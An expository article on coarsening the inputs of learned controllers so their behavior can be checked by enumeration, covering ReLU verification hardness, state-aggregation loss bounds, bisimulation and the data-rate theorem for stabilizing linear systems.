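# Coarsening the inputs of learned systems so that their behavior can be checked

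## What it means to coarsen an input, and why it helps checking

Input coarsening is a way of designing automated systems, mainly systems that learn from data, so that people can check their behavior before relying on it. The designer adds a step that removes detail from the input before the system receives it. The step might round a distance to the nearest hundred meters, replace an exact position with the grid square around it, or reduce a camera image to a few words. The system acts only on this simplified description. There are far fewer descriptions than situations, so a tester can sometimes check how the system behaves on every one. The drawback is that the system cannot respond to the removed detail, some of which may have mattered.

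Suppose a thermostat receives one of three words, "cold", "fine" or "hot", and then heats, idles or cools. A person can test every possible input in a minute. Now suppose a neural network does the same job but receives the temperature to six decimal places. Between 0 and 40 degrees Celsius it has about forty million possible inputs, and testing a thousand of them doesn't show what the network does with the rest.

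### Policies, specifications and the closed loop

A system's *policy* is the rule that maps what it observes to what it does. The thermostat's policy is a table with three rows. In more ambitious systems the policy is usually a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and error scored with a numerical reward. The standard mathematical frame for this kind of learning is the Markov decision process, which Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, write as a list of five things, ⟨S, A, P, R, γ⟩:

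- S is the set of states the world can be in (for the thermostat, room temperatures).
- A is the set of actions (heat, idle, cool).
- P gives the transitions: P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′.
- R gives the reward: R(s, a) is a number attached to taking action a in state s, for instance a penalty for every degree away from 20 and for the energy burned.
- γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1 and is never exactly 1. A reward t steps in the future counts for γ^t times its face value.

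"Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action. This definition takes S and A to be finite. One purpose of coarsening is to turn a continuous quantity, such as temperature, into a finite set of values.

A *specification* is a precise statement of what the system must always or never do. Specifications can be hard to write. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives the example of a classifier for animal pictures, which is correct if it labels dogs as dogs. Proving this would require a mathematical definition of which arrays of pixels show a dog, and anyone who could write that definition would hardly need the network. Other properties can be written as formulas, such as that small changes to an image do not change its label, that a loan decision does not depend on the applicant's gender, or that whenever some quantity reaches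 a critical threshold, it soon falls back below it.

Some specifications concern one decision at a time. Marzari and colleagues describe a robot that steers by laser range measurements and must never choose "forward" when an obstacle is directly ahead. A tester can check this by examining the policy alone. The specification "the robot never collides with anything" instead concerns the *closed loop*, which is the policy and its environment taken together over time, with each action changing the next input. A policy can pass every single-step check and still violate a closed-loop specification, because small errors accumulate over a long run. The thermostat could turn on the heat at every "cold" and the pipes could still freeze if somebody left a window open. To rule that out, the tester needs a model of the room as well as the three-row table.

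### Why an ordinary network is hard to check

Most research on checking networks deals with ReLU (rectified linear unit) networks. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. Even very small ReLU networks can be hard to understand. Bollig shows two that each have two inputs, three ReLU units and one output. The first has weights of 1, 0 and −1 and computes exactly the larger of its two inputs. The second has weights such as 0.33 and 1.13. It turns the inputs (3, 2) into 3.049 and (4, 9) into 9.026, but it is unclear what function it computes in general.

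The basic checking problem, called reachability, is whether any input that meets one condition produces an output that meets another. A tester uses the second condition to describe forbidden outputs, so the desired answer is "no". If the tester knew which units were on (passing a positive value) and which were off, the network would reduce to linear equations, which can be solved quickly. But n units allow up to 2^n on-off patterns, and *Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification* (2023) states that an exact answer can require solving up to 2^n linear subproblems. For a tiny network of 300 units, that is up to about 2 × 10^90 subproblems.

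Practical tools skip most of the patterns. Many compute a safe but loose estimate of the possible outputs. If the estimate is too loose to decide the question, they split the input region and try again. Marzari and colleagues point out that, in the worst case, this splitting takes exponentially many rounds.

Theoretical results suggest that no general shortcut exists. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, repaired an earlier proof by Katz and colleagues and showed that reachability for ReLU networks is NP-complete. This means that a proposed "yes" can be confirmed quickly (here, from the right on-off pattern), and that a fast method for the problem would yield fast methods for thousands of other hard problems, such as finding the shortest tour through a list of cities. Sälzer and Lange found that the problem remains hard even for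 networks with a single layer and a single output. It stops being hard if the number of ReLU units is capped, so the difficulty comes from the patterns. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves the matching result for two-layer networks on the reverse question of whether all permitted inputs give permitted outputs.

NP-completeness does not prove that a problem requires exponential time. Whether NP-complete problems have fast methods was still an open question in December 2026, according to *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog of the theorists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch. Either all of these problems have one or none does. Many researchers had assumed that 3-SAT, the logic puzzle from which the others derive, needs exponential time. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the same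 blog, reports that OpenAI refuted this assumption in October 2026 with a faster algorithm. The algorithm does not speed up NP problems in general, because rewriting many of them as 3-SAT adds too many variables. So no fast general method is known for exactly checking networks of any size.

### The form f(q(x))

Coarsening replaces a detailed input x with q(x), where the *coarsening map* q sends every x to one member of a finite set S. The system f then acts on q(x), so its overall behavior is f(q(x)). Jia and Rinard (2021) write their networks this way in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*. All the detailed inputs that q sends to the same coarse input form a *cell*. For the thermostat, q might send everything below 18 degrees to "cold", everything from 18 to 22 to "fine" and the rest to "hot", which makes three cells.

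If two inputs x and x′ lie in the same cell, then q(x) = q(x′), so f(q(x)) = f(q(x′)). The system must therefore act identically throughout a cell. This does not depend on the internals of f, so it holds whether f has three units or three billion.

Checking a system on its coarse inputs assumes that nothing reaches the system except through q. If a thermostat also has a clock, the time of day is another input that the tester has to count. If the system has memory, its action can depend on the whole sequence of coarse inputs, and there are |S|^t sequences of length t. A policy that acts on q(x) also faces a partially observable process, because different states of the world can produce the same coarse input. Memory is the usual remedy, so designers who add it to recover lost performance make the system harder to check.

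The main benefit of coarsening is that it gives the tester a finite list of inputs to check. Take a specification of the form "for every x, if P(x) holds then R holds of the output", where P is a condition on the situation and R a condition on the response. Jia and Rinard check it by *enumeration*, which means collecting every coarse input that some x satisfying P can produce, running the system on each, and checking that each output satisfies R. This takes at most |S| runs, and if they all pass, they prove the specification, because no case is left untested. For the rule "never heat above 24 degrees", the thermostat's tester only needs to try "hot".

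The rule "never heat above 20 degrees" covers temperatures in two cells, "fine" and "hot", so the thermostat must not heat at "fine" either, even when the room is at 18.5. If we add a second rule, "always heat below 19", no thermostat with these three words can obey both, however it is trained. The "fine" cell is now a mixed cell, meaning that it contains situations that call for different actions.

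Coarse inputs also give people words for writing rules. A building manager can read "if hot, do not heat" and object to it, whereas nobody can write a rule about pixels that picks out dogs. If S is small enough, the entire policy fits on a page. How useful this is depends on whether the words mean what they seem to mean. A thermometer and two thresholds ensure that "hot" does, but this is much less certain when a learned network produces the words, as in concept bottlenecks, which pass a prediction through a layer of human-named concepts.

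Coarsening also removes the effect of small disturbances within a cell. A sensor error that moves the reading from 19.8 to 20.3 doesn't change what the thermostat does. Proving such robustness for an ordinary network is one of the hard problems above, but for f(q(x)) it holds at any x whose whole neighborhood lies within one cell. Jia and Rinard's usual map rounds each input to the nearest multiple of a step s, measured from some starting value. A reading in the middle of a cell then tolerates an error of up to s/2, but the tolerance shrinks to almost nothing near a boundary. For example, the thermostat idles at 21.99 degrees and cools at 22.01. The system is sensitive to small errors only near the boundaries, where a tester can find the sensitivity.

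### How fast the cases multiply

If a system has n inputs and q sorts each of them separately into k levels, the number of coarse inputs is k^n. (With unequal numbers of levels it is their product. The five inputs of Jia and Rinard's aircraft collision-avoidance networks have 32, 41, 41, 4 and 4 levels, which comes to 860,672 cases.)

| Inputs (n) | 2 levels each | 10 levels each | 40 levels each |
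|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 1,000 | 64,000 |
| 5 | 32 | 100,000 | about 100 million |
| 10 | 1,024 | 10 billion | about 10^16 |
| 20 | about 1 million | 10^20 | about 10^32 |

At a million runs per second, checking every combination of ten inputs with ten levels each takes under three hours. With twenty such inputs, it takes about three million years. Cutting the levels from ten to five reduces that to about three years, but this is still too long for most purposes, and it halves the resolution of every input. Merging inputs helps when they are strongly correlated, because the coarsening can then group them jointly and leave out combinations that never occur. Even with merging, images have too many possible values to check this way. A 100-by-100-pixel image in which each pixel is either black or white has 2^10,000 possible values, a number with more than three thousand digits.

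Two of the hardness results show when coarsening makes it feasible to test every case. Sälzer and Lange's proof turns a 3-SAT formula into a network whose inputs stand for the formula's true-or-false variables, and much of the proof is spent making real-valued inputs behave like 0 or 1. Coarsening every input to two levels would enforce this directly, and the problem would stay just as hard as the number of inputs grows. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves that exact verification is NP-complete even for ReLU networks that are four units wide and take four real-valued inputs. If those four inputs are coarsened to 40 levels each, the tester has 2.56 million cases to run, and the network's depth affects only how long each run takes. Coarsening helps when there are few inputs, and nearly everything people have tried with it either starts from a handful of measurements or looks for a way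 to get down to a handful.

### Coarser inputs, coarser models, coarser weights

People use the names "abstraction" and "quantization" for input coarsening and for two other practices, so it is easy to assume that a guarantee for one practice holds for another.

Model abstraction simplifies the description that the checking tool works on, without changing the running system. For example, even if a thermostat receives the exact temperature, an engineer who wants to prove something about it may divide the temperatures into three ranges and note which range can follow which. Ten minutes of heating will take some cold rooms to "fine" and leave very cold ones "cold", so the engineer's model has to allow both. It then also allows a room to stay cold forever under constant heating, which would not happen with a working heater. Such a model is an *over-approximation*, meaning that it includes every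 real behavior and possibly some that cannot occur. Checks based on it are *sound*: they never pass a system that violates the specification, though they may raise false alarms. *Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification* applies the same idea to the network itself, replacing it during checking with a smaller one whose outputs enclose those of the original.

Control engineers often build a finite model of a machine, design a controller for the model, and transfer the controller to the machine. Reissig, Weber and Rungger (2015), in *Feedback Refinement Relations for the Synthesis of Symbolic Controllers*, observed that although the model is coarse, under the usual theory the transferred controller still needs the machine's exact state as input, which real sensors seldom supply. The controller must also contain the finite model, which sometimes has millions of states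 and billions of transitions. The paper gives a condition on the model and machine that lets the controller run on coarse readings alone, and proves it both necessary and sufficient. When the condition holds, the controller and the checker use the same cells, and both can treat a cell as a single *abstract state*. Model abstraction is still needed alongside input coarsening, because any proof about the closed loop also needs a manageable model of the environment.

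Weight quantization stores a network's internal numbers at lower precision, such as 8 bits each instead of 32, to save memory and time. The network still accepts all the same inputs, so the tester has just as many cases to check. Quantization also slightly changes the network's behavior, and *Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification* rules it out as an aid to proof because it lacks formal bounds on the error.

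### Where the coarsening sits

A designer can put the map q at the sensor, in a middle layer of the network, or just before the output. All three placements give the system finitely many behaviors, but they differ in who sets the boundaries of the cells.

When the input is coarsened at the sensor, the designer sets the boundaries between categories in advance and in terms of the measurements themselves, such as 18 to 22 degrees. Everything downstream receives only q(x), so only this placement limits what the whole system perceives. When coarsening happens just before the output, the system computes q(f(x)). For example, a network works out an exact steering angle and a last step rounds it to left, straight or right. Every classifier does something similar. The list of possible actions is short, but the network can use every detail of x to choose among them, so finding out which situations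 lead to "left" still means solving the hard verification problem.

The middle placement has the form g(q(h(x))). A first network h, the *encoder*, turns raw data into a few quantities, q makes them coarse, and a second part g decides. A tester can check g on every coarse input. This is useful for systems that start from images or text, where coarsening the raw input directly would still leave too many cells (k^n) to enumerate. But h receives the full raw input, and its training determines which images fall in which cell. For example, enumeration can prove that g brakes whenever the coarse description includes "pedestrian". It can't show that h outputs "pedestrian" when someone steps into the road, because h is an ordinary network and is as difficult to check as any other.

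## Grouping states together and the reward it costs

A thermostat that receives only "cold", "fine" or "hot" has to treat 18.5 degrees and 21.5 degrees alike, so it will sometimes waste gas or leave the room chilly. The theory of *state aggregation*, also called state abstraction, measures such losses by comparing the reward of a policy that acts on the cell q(s) alone with that of the best policy that has the full state s. Researchers in reinforcement learning developed the theory mainly to speed up learning, since a learner with fewer states needs less experience, but the mathematics applies equally to systems that people coarsen in order to check them.

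### Planning and learning on cells

To plan with cells, a designer needs rewards and transition probabilities for them. The usual recipe gives each state s a weight w(s), with the weights in each cell adding up to 1, and takes averages:

- The reward for action a in cell c is the sum, over the states s in c, of w(s) R(s, a).
- The probability that a leads from c to another cell c′ is the sum, over the states s in c, of w(s) times the probability that a leads from s to any state in c′.

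Grouping states into cells gives a smaller Markov decision process whose states are the cells. Any standard planning method can find its best policy. The running system applies that policy by finding the cell that contains its current state and taking the action assigned to that cell.

The averaged model can misdescribe the real system. Suppose the thermostat reads whole degrees, "fine" covers 18 to 22 degrees with equal weights, and each ten-minute period of idling cools the room by one degree. Only a room at 18 degrees then drops to "cold", so in the averaged model a "fine" room becomes "cold" with probability 1/5 in each period of idling. But the real room cools deterministically, and from 22 degrees it takes exactly five periods to become "cold".

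A learner can also work without a model. In Q-learning, it keeps a table with one number Q(c, a) for each cell c and action a. This number estimates the total discounted reward from taking a in c and acting well afterwards. After each step, the learner moves Q(c, a) toward r + γ max Q(c′, a′), where r is the reward just received, c′ is the new cell and the maximum is over the next actions a′. The thermostat's table has nine entries. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1995), in *Reinforcement Learning with Soft State Aggregation*, proved that under suitable conditions this procedure converges to the solution of an averaged process, built from the rewards and transitions the learner encounters in the long run. The weights in the average then depend on which states the learner visits. This may be an advantage. Van Roy (2006), in *Performance Loss Bounds for Approximate Value Iteration with State Aggregation*,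 found benefits in weighting states by how often a suitable policy visits them.

### Five standards for merging

*Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) presents a hierarchy of conditions for merging states, which the same researchers restate in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*. In the table below, each condition permits at least as much merging as the one above it. The *optimal value* of an action in a state, written Q*(s, a), is the total discounted reward from taking that action and behaving optimally from then on.

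| Merged states must share | Planning on the cells | Q-learning on the cells |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards, and probabilities of reaching each cell | Optimal | Converges to an optimal policy |
| The value of every action under every policy | Optimal | Converges to an optimal policy |
| The optimal value of every action | Optimal | Converges to an optimal policy |
| The best action and its value | Optimal | May never settle, but its top-rated action is optimal |
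| The best action | Can go wrong | Can settle on a bad policy |

Walsh and colleagues illustrate the lower rows with a grid world whose four variables are the position coordinates X and Y, a color and a counter. Color and counter can each take d values, and the agent can raise either by one at a cost. Raising the counter always costs 1, so the counter never matters. Raising the color costs more the higher the color already is, so a standard that preserves the value of every action must keep the color. But raising the color is never a good action, so a standard that preserves only the best action and its value can drop it. With d = 100, the first standard reduces the number of color and counter combinations from 10,000 to 100, and the second reduces it to 1.

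The example of dropping the color shows why Q-learning may not converge when merged states share only the best action and its value. The values of the other actions can differ between the merged states, so the estimates for those actions are averages that shift whenever the learner's behavior changes. These averages never exceed the value of the best action, so the learner's top choice is still correct.

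Merging all states that share a best action causes worse trouble. Suppose a courier at a fork can go left to a house where ringing the bell earns a reward of 10, or right to a house where ringing earns 2. Taking the right road also earns 1 on the way. The best action at both doors is to ring, so this standard allows them to be merged into one cell. With γ = 0.9, going left is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 and going right is worth 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8. After merging, however, ringing appears to earn the average reward of 6, which makes left worth 5.4 and right worth 6.4, so the planner sends the courier right.

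The cells in this example can express the optimal policy ("at the fork go left, at a door ring"), but planning fails to find it because the merged values are misleading. Walsh and colleagues note that methods that search policies directly, without estimating values, may still work here.

Under this coarsest standard, which needs only one cell per action, q becomes the policy. For the thermostat, the cells would be "situations in which to heat", "situations in which to idle" and "situations in which to cool". Having so few cells might appeal most to someone who wants to check a system, but the table from cells to actions is trivial, and all the difficulty of checking is in q.

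### Bisimulation

The strictest standard in the table is *bisimulation*. Two states are bisimilar if, for every action, they give the same immediate reward and the same probability of moving into each group of bisimilar states. The definition refers to itself, but a computer can find the groups by repeated splitting. It starts by grouping states with equal rewards, then splits any group whose members differ in their chances of reaching some other group, and repeats this until no group needs splitting. An agent that starts in one of two bisimilar states cannot tell from its rewards which one it started in, whatever actions it takes. Because merged states have the same rewards and transition probabilities, the recipe above averages equal numbers, and the smaller process describes the original exactly.

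*On the relation of bisimulation, model irrelevance, and corresponding regret bounds* (2025) shows that states which meet the equal-model standard are bisimilar, but that the reverse is not always true. Bisimulation may therefore merge more states, although researchers often treat the two as the same.

Exact merging is useful when a problem contains redundant states. An agent whose feedback arrives ten steps late has to remember its last ten actions, which multiplies the number of states by about a million if there are four possible actions. *Delayed homomorphic reinforcement learning for environments with delayed feedback* (2026) merges the remembered histories that lead to the same beliefs about the current state. The number of samples needed for learning then no longer depends explicitly on the delay, and the learned policy can be applied to the original problem with no loss.

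Most problems are hard to compress exactly. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (Rosas, 2026) computed exact bisimulations for three small standard test problems, which compressed none of them. A looser relation that also allows actions to be relabeled compressed all three, though one by only about 5 percent. With relabeling, "step with the free leg" can count as one action, although it means the left leg in some postures and the right leg in others.

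### The price of merging states that nearly match

Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, replaced equality with closeness. They scale rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and allow q to merge two states only if, for every action, their optimal values differ by at most ε. The weights within each cell can be anything. The system then follows the best policy of the averaged process. Compared with the best policy of the original process, its loss from any starting state is at most

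2ε / (1 − γ)².

The proof has three steps, which are easiest to follow with numbers. Take γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01.

1. *Values on the cells are nearly right.* Let D be the largest gap between an action's value in the averaged process and its true optimal value. Averaging over a cell introduces an error of at most ε. The values of the next cells may also be wrong by up to D, which counts for γD after discounting. So D ≤ ε + γD, and therefore D ≤ ε/(1 − γ), here 0.1. (Abel and colleagues reach the same figure by induction, adding up ε + γε + γ²ε and so on.)
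2. *One decision costs little.* The planner picks the action that looks best. It may underrate the truly best action by 0.1 and overrate its own choice by 0.1, so a single decision loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ), here 0.2.
3. *The losses add up.* The system can lose this much at every step, and discounting multiplies the total by at most 1/(1 − γ). That makes 2.

A system that collects the maximum reward forever gets 1/(1 − γ) = 10, so the theorem rules out losing more than a fifth of the largest possible total. The guarantee weakens quickly as γ approaches 1 and the distant future counts for more:

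| γ | Largest possible total | Bound on the loss when ε = 0.01 | ε at which the bound becomes meaningless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 2 | 0.05 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 8 | 0.025 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 200 | 0.005 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 20,000 | 0.0005 |

At γ = 0.99 the theorem allows a loss of 200 when the maximum return is 100, so it guarantees nothing. The meaning of ε also depends on how rewards are scaled. If the penalty for the worst outcome is a thousand times the penalty for a minute's delay, then ε = 0.01 is equivalent to a ten-minute delay.

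Actual losses can be far smaller than the bound. In the experiments of Abel and colleagues, all with γ = 0.95, merging states in a small taxi problem at ε = 0.02 caused no loss, although the bound allowed a loss of up to 16 out of 20. Above ε = 0.025, performance fell sharply. They attribute this to the problem's single goal. In their account, the taxi receives no reward once a cell merges states it must tell apart to deliver its passengers. In a randomly generated problem with 100 states, where many different policies are nearly optimal, value declined smoothly as the cells grew. No two states in that problem had identical optimal values, so exact merging would not have reduced the number of states.

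The condition is hard to use in practice because a designer has to know the optimal values to test it. Abel and colleagues solved each problem completely before merging its states. They also prove a bound for a condition that can be tested beforehand, which requires merged states to have rewards, and probabilities of reaching each cell, within ε of each other. But this bound has a denominator of (1 − γ)³ and grows with the number of states. For 100 states, with γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01 as before, it allows a loss of about 1,800 when the maximum possible total reward is 10.

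A *bisimulation metric* gives a better measure of closeness. It defines the distance between states s and s′ as the largest value, over all actions a, of

|R(s, a) − R(s′, a)| + γW,

where W compares where the two states lead. It is the smallest average distance over which one would have to shift probability to turn one set of next-state chances into the other. *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes* (2025) recalls a result by Ferns and colleagues that the optimal values of two states never differ by more than this distance. The same reasoning covers the value of each action, so merging only states within distance ε satisfies the condition for the 2ε/(1 − γ)² bound, and nobody has to solve the original problem first.

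All of these conditions apply to every state, including those the system almost never enters. *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Mustakim and Lehnert, 2026) instead weights the errors by how often the optimal policy and the abstract policy visit each state. The resulting bound has one fewer factor of 1/(1 − γ) and no longer depends on the number of states, which can be infinite. If γ = 0.9 and the weighted errors in rewards and transitions are both 0.01, the loss is at most 1.1 out of 10. However, the weighted errors can be small even when the merged model is badly wrong about rare states, which may matter most to someone checking a system for accidents.

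Mustakim and Lehnert also show that coarse cells can improve performance. Their example is the children's game of "hot and cold" on an endless grid, where the agent learns only whether its last step took it closer to the goal. The agent trains within three steps of the goal and then has to start from much farther away. With too few cells it cannot express a good policy, and with too many it keeps meeting cells it never saw in training. Agents that remembered only one or two recent steps made many more wrong moves than agents that remembered four.

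### Counting bits

The designer still has to decide how fine the cells should be. Abel, Arumugam and colleagues (2019), in *State Abstraction as Compression in Apprenticeship Learning*, treat this as a problem of data compression. They assume that an expert is available to imitate, and look for the coarsening map that minimizes

(number of cells) + β × (expert's value − value of the policy on cells).

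The constant β converts lost reward into an equivalent number of cells. No efficient method is known for minimizing the resulting total, so the algorithm minimizes an upper bound on it. This bound replaces the number of cells with their entropy, which is roughly the average number of bits needed to record which cell the system is in, and replaces lost reward with a measure of how much the cell policy's choices differ from the expert's. The algorithm starts from random cells. In each round, it moves every state to the cell whose policy best matches the expert's behavior in that state, with a bonus for frequently used cells, and then resets each cell's policy to the expert's average behavior in that cell.

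They tested it on an 11-by-11 grid divided into four rooms, with a reward in one corner. At β = 0 the algorithm usually put all the states in one cell and lost about 0.45 in value. Two cells were enough for a policy nearly as good as the expert's, and from about β = 1 the cell policies matched the expert. Raising β further produced up to nine cells but no further gain in reward.

A tester wants fewer cells to check, which is not quite the same as fewer bits. A cell that the system enters once in a million steps adds almost nothing to the entropy, and the theorem that connects the substitute to the original goal leaves out cells below a chosen frequency. Someone checking a specification by enumeration still has to run these rare cells. Abel and colleagues extended the method to the video game Breakout by using a neural network to compress the screen into 25 continuous numbers. This reduced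 the information that reached the policy but did not produce a finite list of inputs to test.

Rosas removes the need for an expert and lets the resolution change during learning. He proves that the error in the values an agent learns on an abstraction is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the sum of the learning error, which measures how far the agent is from solving the simplified problem, and the abstraction error, which comes from a bisimulation metric. More practice reduces only the learning error, so the agent should start with a coarse abstraction and refine it once the learning error has fallen to the size of the abstraction error. On the three test problems where exact bisimulation had given no reduction, agents using this rule reached optimal performance while keeping 32, 16 and 13 percent of the combinations of state and action, measured by information content. The method may assign a state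 to its abstract states at random, so a designer who wants fixed cells for checking has to impose them separately. Rosas tested it only on problems small enough to write out as tables.

### Guarantees for learned abstractions

For larger problems, a neural network has to learn the coarsening map. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes methods that train an encoder to place two states close together when their bisimulation distance is small. One well-known version makes the agent more robust to visual distractions, but its encodings can all become the same or grow without bound, and it assumes that transitions follow a normal distribution. A later method drops that assumption and estimates similarity from samples.

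Several recent theorems cover abstractions that fit only roughly. *A Contractive Feedback Semantics for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an explicit bound on the error in value if the mismatch in rewards and transitions stays below a known limit at every state. Establishing that limit for a neural encoder is itself a hard verification problem. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) shows that an agent can learn on cells without knowing how large the mismatch is, though this adds a fixed amount to its losses. The paper also proves that its bound on the value lost per episode is tight up to a constant factor.

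Other work recovers performance by changing how the policy for the grouped states is applied to the original states. *On the relation of bisimulation, model irrelevance, and corresponding regret bounds* compares a naive and a "smart" way to do this, and finds that the smart one has strictly better guarantees and performs significantly better on randomly generated problems. In *Realizable Abstractions* (2025), a high-level policy chooses which cell to enter next, and low-level policies with access to the detailed state carry out the move. Such methods can undo the benefit for checking if they make the action depend on more than the cell.

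All of these bounds concern reward. They can become vacuous when the reward depends on something the agent cannot observe, as in the Tiger problem, where an agent must open one of two doors and a tiger is behind one of them. *The Myhill-Nerode Theorem for Bounded Interaction* (2026) notes that its own bound is vacuous there because the penalty of 100 depends on a distinction missing from the observations. A vacuous bound at least makes the problem visible. When the reward omits a danger, the bound can show no loss at all. Suppose the thermostat's reward depends only on comfort and gas use, and the state also records whether the boiler's flue is blocked. A room at 17 degrees with a blocked flue is then bisimilar to one at 17 degrees with a clear flue, since both yield the same rewards forever. Merging them loses no reward, but the thermostat then heats the room even when the blocked flue makes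 it dangerous to run the boiler.

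## How little a controller can see and still keep a system stable

The bounds on lost reward rise gradually as the inputs get coarser. Control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with steering machines and processes, adds a hard limit on how coarse they can be. A room that is one degree too warm cools down by itself, so a crude thermostat can manage it. But when a broomstick is balanced on a palm, a small tilt grows unless somebody corrects it. Engineers call such a system unstable. If the controller's information about an unstable system is too coarse, no policy can correct the errors as fast as they grow. For linear systems, whose next state is a weighted sum of the present state variables and actions, control theorists have worked out exactly where this limit lies.

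### The data-rate theorem

Take a system whose state is a single number x, which changes at each step according to

x(t+1) = 3x(t) + u(t),

where u is the controller's action and the target is x = 0. Without control, the distance from the target triples at every step. Suppose the controller knows only that x lies somewhere in an interval of length L. A sensor divides the interval into N equal cells and reports which one contains x, so the controller now knows x to within L/N. The system then triples this uncertainty. The action can shift the interval left or right but cannot shorten it, so its new length is 3L/N.

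Let x start somewhere between −8 and 8. With two cells, the sensor might report "between 0 and 8". The best action is −12, which puts the next state between −12 and 12. The interval's length has grown from 16 to 24, and it will keep growing by half at every step. With four cells, the sensor might report "between 0 and 4". The action −6 then puts the next state between −6 and 6, an interval of length 12, and after ten steps the length is below 1. Three cells keep the length constant, which is enough only if nothing disturbs the system. If random disturbances can push x by up to B in either direction, a sensor with N cells turns an interval of length L into one of length 3L/N + 2B. With three cells the length grows by 2B at every step, while with four it settles at 8B.

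A report that picks out one of N cells carries log₂ N bits, so this system needs more than log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits per step. Systems with several state variables have several *eigenvalues*. Each is the factor by which the system multiplies a displacement in one particular direction, and it is unstable if its absolute value is at least 1. The data-rate theorem states that a controller can stabilize a linear system only if it receives, per step, more than

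the sum of log₂ |λ| over all unstable eigenvalues λ.

As with one variable, the sensor's report has to shrink the uncertain region by a larger factor than the system expands it. Along the unstable directions, the system multiplies the region's volume by the product of the unstable eigenvalues at each step. With eigenvalues 3, 2 and 0.5, the sensor must therefore send more than log₂ 6 ≈ 2.58 bits per step. The third direction needs no bits, because displacements in it shrink without control.

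*Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) credits Tatikonda and Mitter, among others, with more general forms of the theorem for systems without noise. Nair and Evans (2005), in *Stabilizability of stochastic linear systems with finite feedback data rates*, extended it to random disturbances. Their limit applies to the average rate, so the number of cells can vary from step to step. A controller that uses two cells at one step and five at the next averages 1.66 bits per step and shrinks the interval to 9/10 of its length every two steps.

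*Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system* (Kostina, Peres and colleagues, 2018) shows how many cells a controller needs when that number must stay fixed. It considers a single variable that the system multiplies by *a* at each step, with random disturbances. The smallest whole number greater than *a* is enough cells, which matches the known lower limit. The controller therefore needs four cells when *a* is 3, and two cells, or one bit per step, when *a* is at least 1 but less than 2. The best earlier result for fixed cell counts, which assumed normally distributed noise, needed one more cell and left open whether that extra cell was necessary.

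For nonlinear systems, how much a controller must see depends on the goal. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* points out that holding such a system at one point, keeping it inside a region, and stabilizing it from anywhere are fundamentally different problems.

### Fixed cells and cells that move

If the disturbance never exceeds B, the whole controller for the tripling system fits in a table with four rows:

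| Cell containing x | Action |
|---|---|
| −4B to −2B | +9B |
| −2B to 0 | +3B |
| 0 to 2B | −3B |
| 2B to 4B | −9B |

A tester can check the closed loop by hand. From the last cell, tripling gives a value between 6B and 12B, the action brings it to between −3B and 3B, and the disturbance can widen that range to between −4B and 4B. The other rows work out the same way. A state that starts within 4B of the target therefore always stays within that distance.

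This proof fails if disturbances have no upper limit. Nair and Evans showed that no fixed, finite set of cells can then keep the system stable. Eventually a large shock throws the state far outside the range that the cells resolve, and the state then grows without limit. Letting the cells change size solves this. In the one-bit design of Kostina and colleagues, sensor and controller both keep track of a limit C within which x should lie. Normally the bit gives only the sign of x, the controller pushes x back toward zero, and C shrinks. Every few steps, the sensor uses the bit to report whether x is still within C. If it isn't, the controller stops acting and multiplies C by a large constant at each step until x is inside again.

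Fu (2009) calls a coarsening map with memory a dynamic quantizer, and describes it as potentially more powerful than a static one but also much more complex. For a tester, the extra power isn't worth the complexity, because memory multiplies the cases to check. The guarantee is also weaker than that of the four-row table. It bounds only the average size of the state, or of some power of it, so a stable system can still, on rare occasions, stray far enough to hit a wall.

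### Where to put the fine cells

In *Stabilization of linear systems with limited information*, Elia and Mitter (2001) found the coarsest static map that stabilizes a linear system with one control input, requiring a quadratic measure of distance from the target to fall at every step. The map is a logarithmic quantizer, whose levels form a geometric sequence, such as ..., 1/4, 1/2, 1, 2, 4, ..., along with the negatives of those values.

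For the tripling system, the controller applies the actions −4, −8 and −16 in the cells 1 to 2, 2 to 4 and 4 to 8. A state between 2 and 4 triples to between 6 and 12, and the action −8 leaves it between −2 and 4, never farther from zero than it started. This is possible only if each cell's outer edge is at most twice its inner edge. If the ratio is slightly less than two, every step brings the state closer to zero.

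Fu (2003) restates the general formula in *Robust Stabilization of Linear Uncertain Systems via Quantized Feedback*. The ratio ρ of one level to the next larger one must be at least (1 − δ)/(1 + δ), where δ is 1 divided by the product of the absolute values of the unstable eigenvalues. An eigenvalue of 3 gives δ = 1/3 and ρ = 1/2, as in the example. The number δ is also the largest relative error the controller can tolerate in its action. An action that is wrong by many units still helps far from the target if it is roughly the right size, but the same error would do harm near the target.

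Logarithmic cells can greatly reduce the number of cells needed. Suppose x is a position up to a kilometer from the target on either side, and the controller has to resolve distances down to a centimeter. Uniform cells one centimeter wide would require 200,000 cells. If each cell instead reaches 1.8 times as far from the target as the one before it, 41 cells are enough, including one in the middle. The ideal version has infinitely many levels, which get closer together near zero. Any real controller has only finitely many, so the state wanders within a small region around zero.

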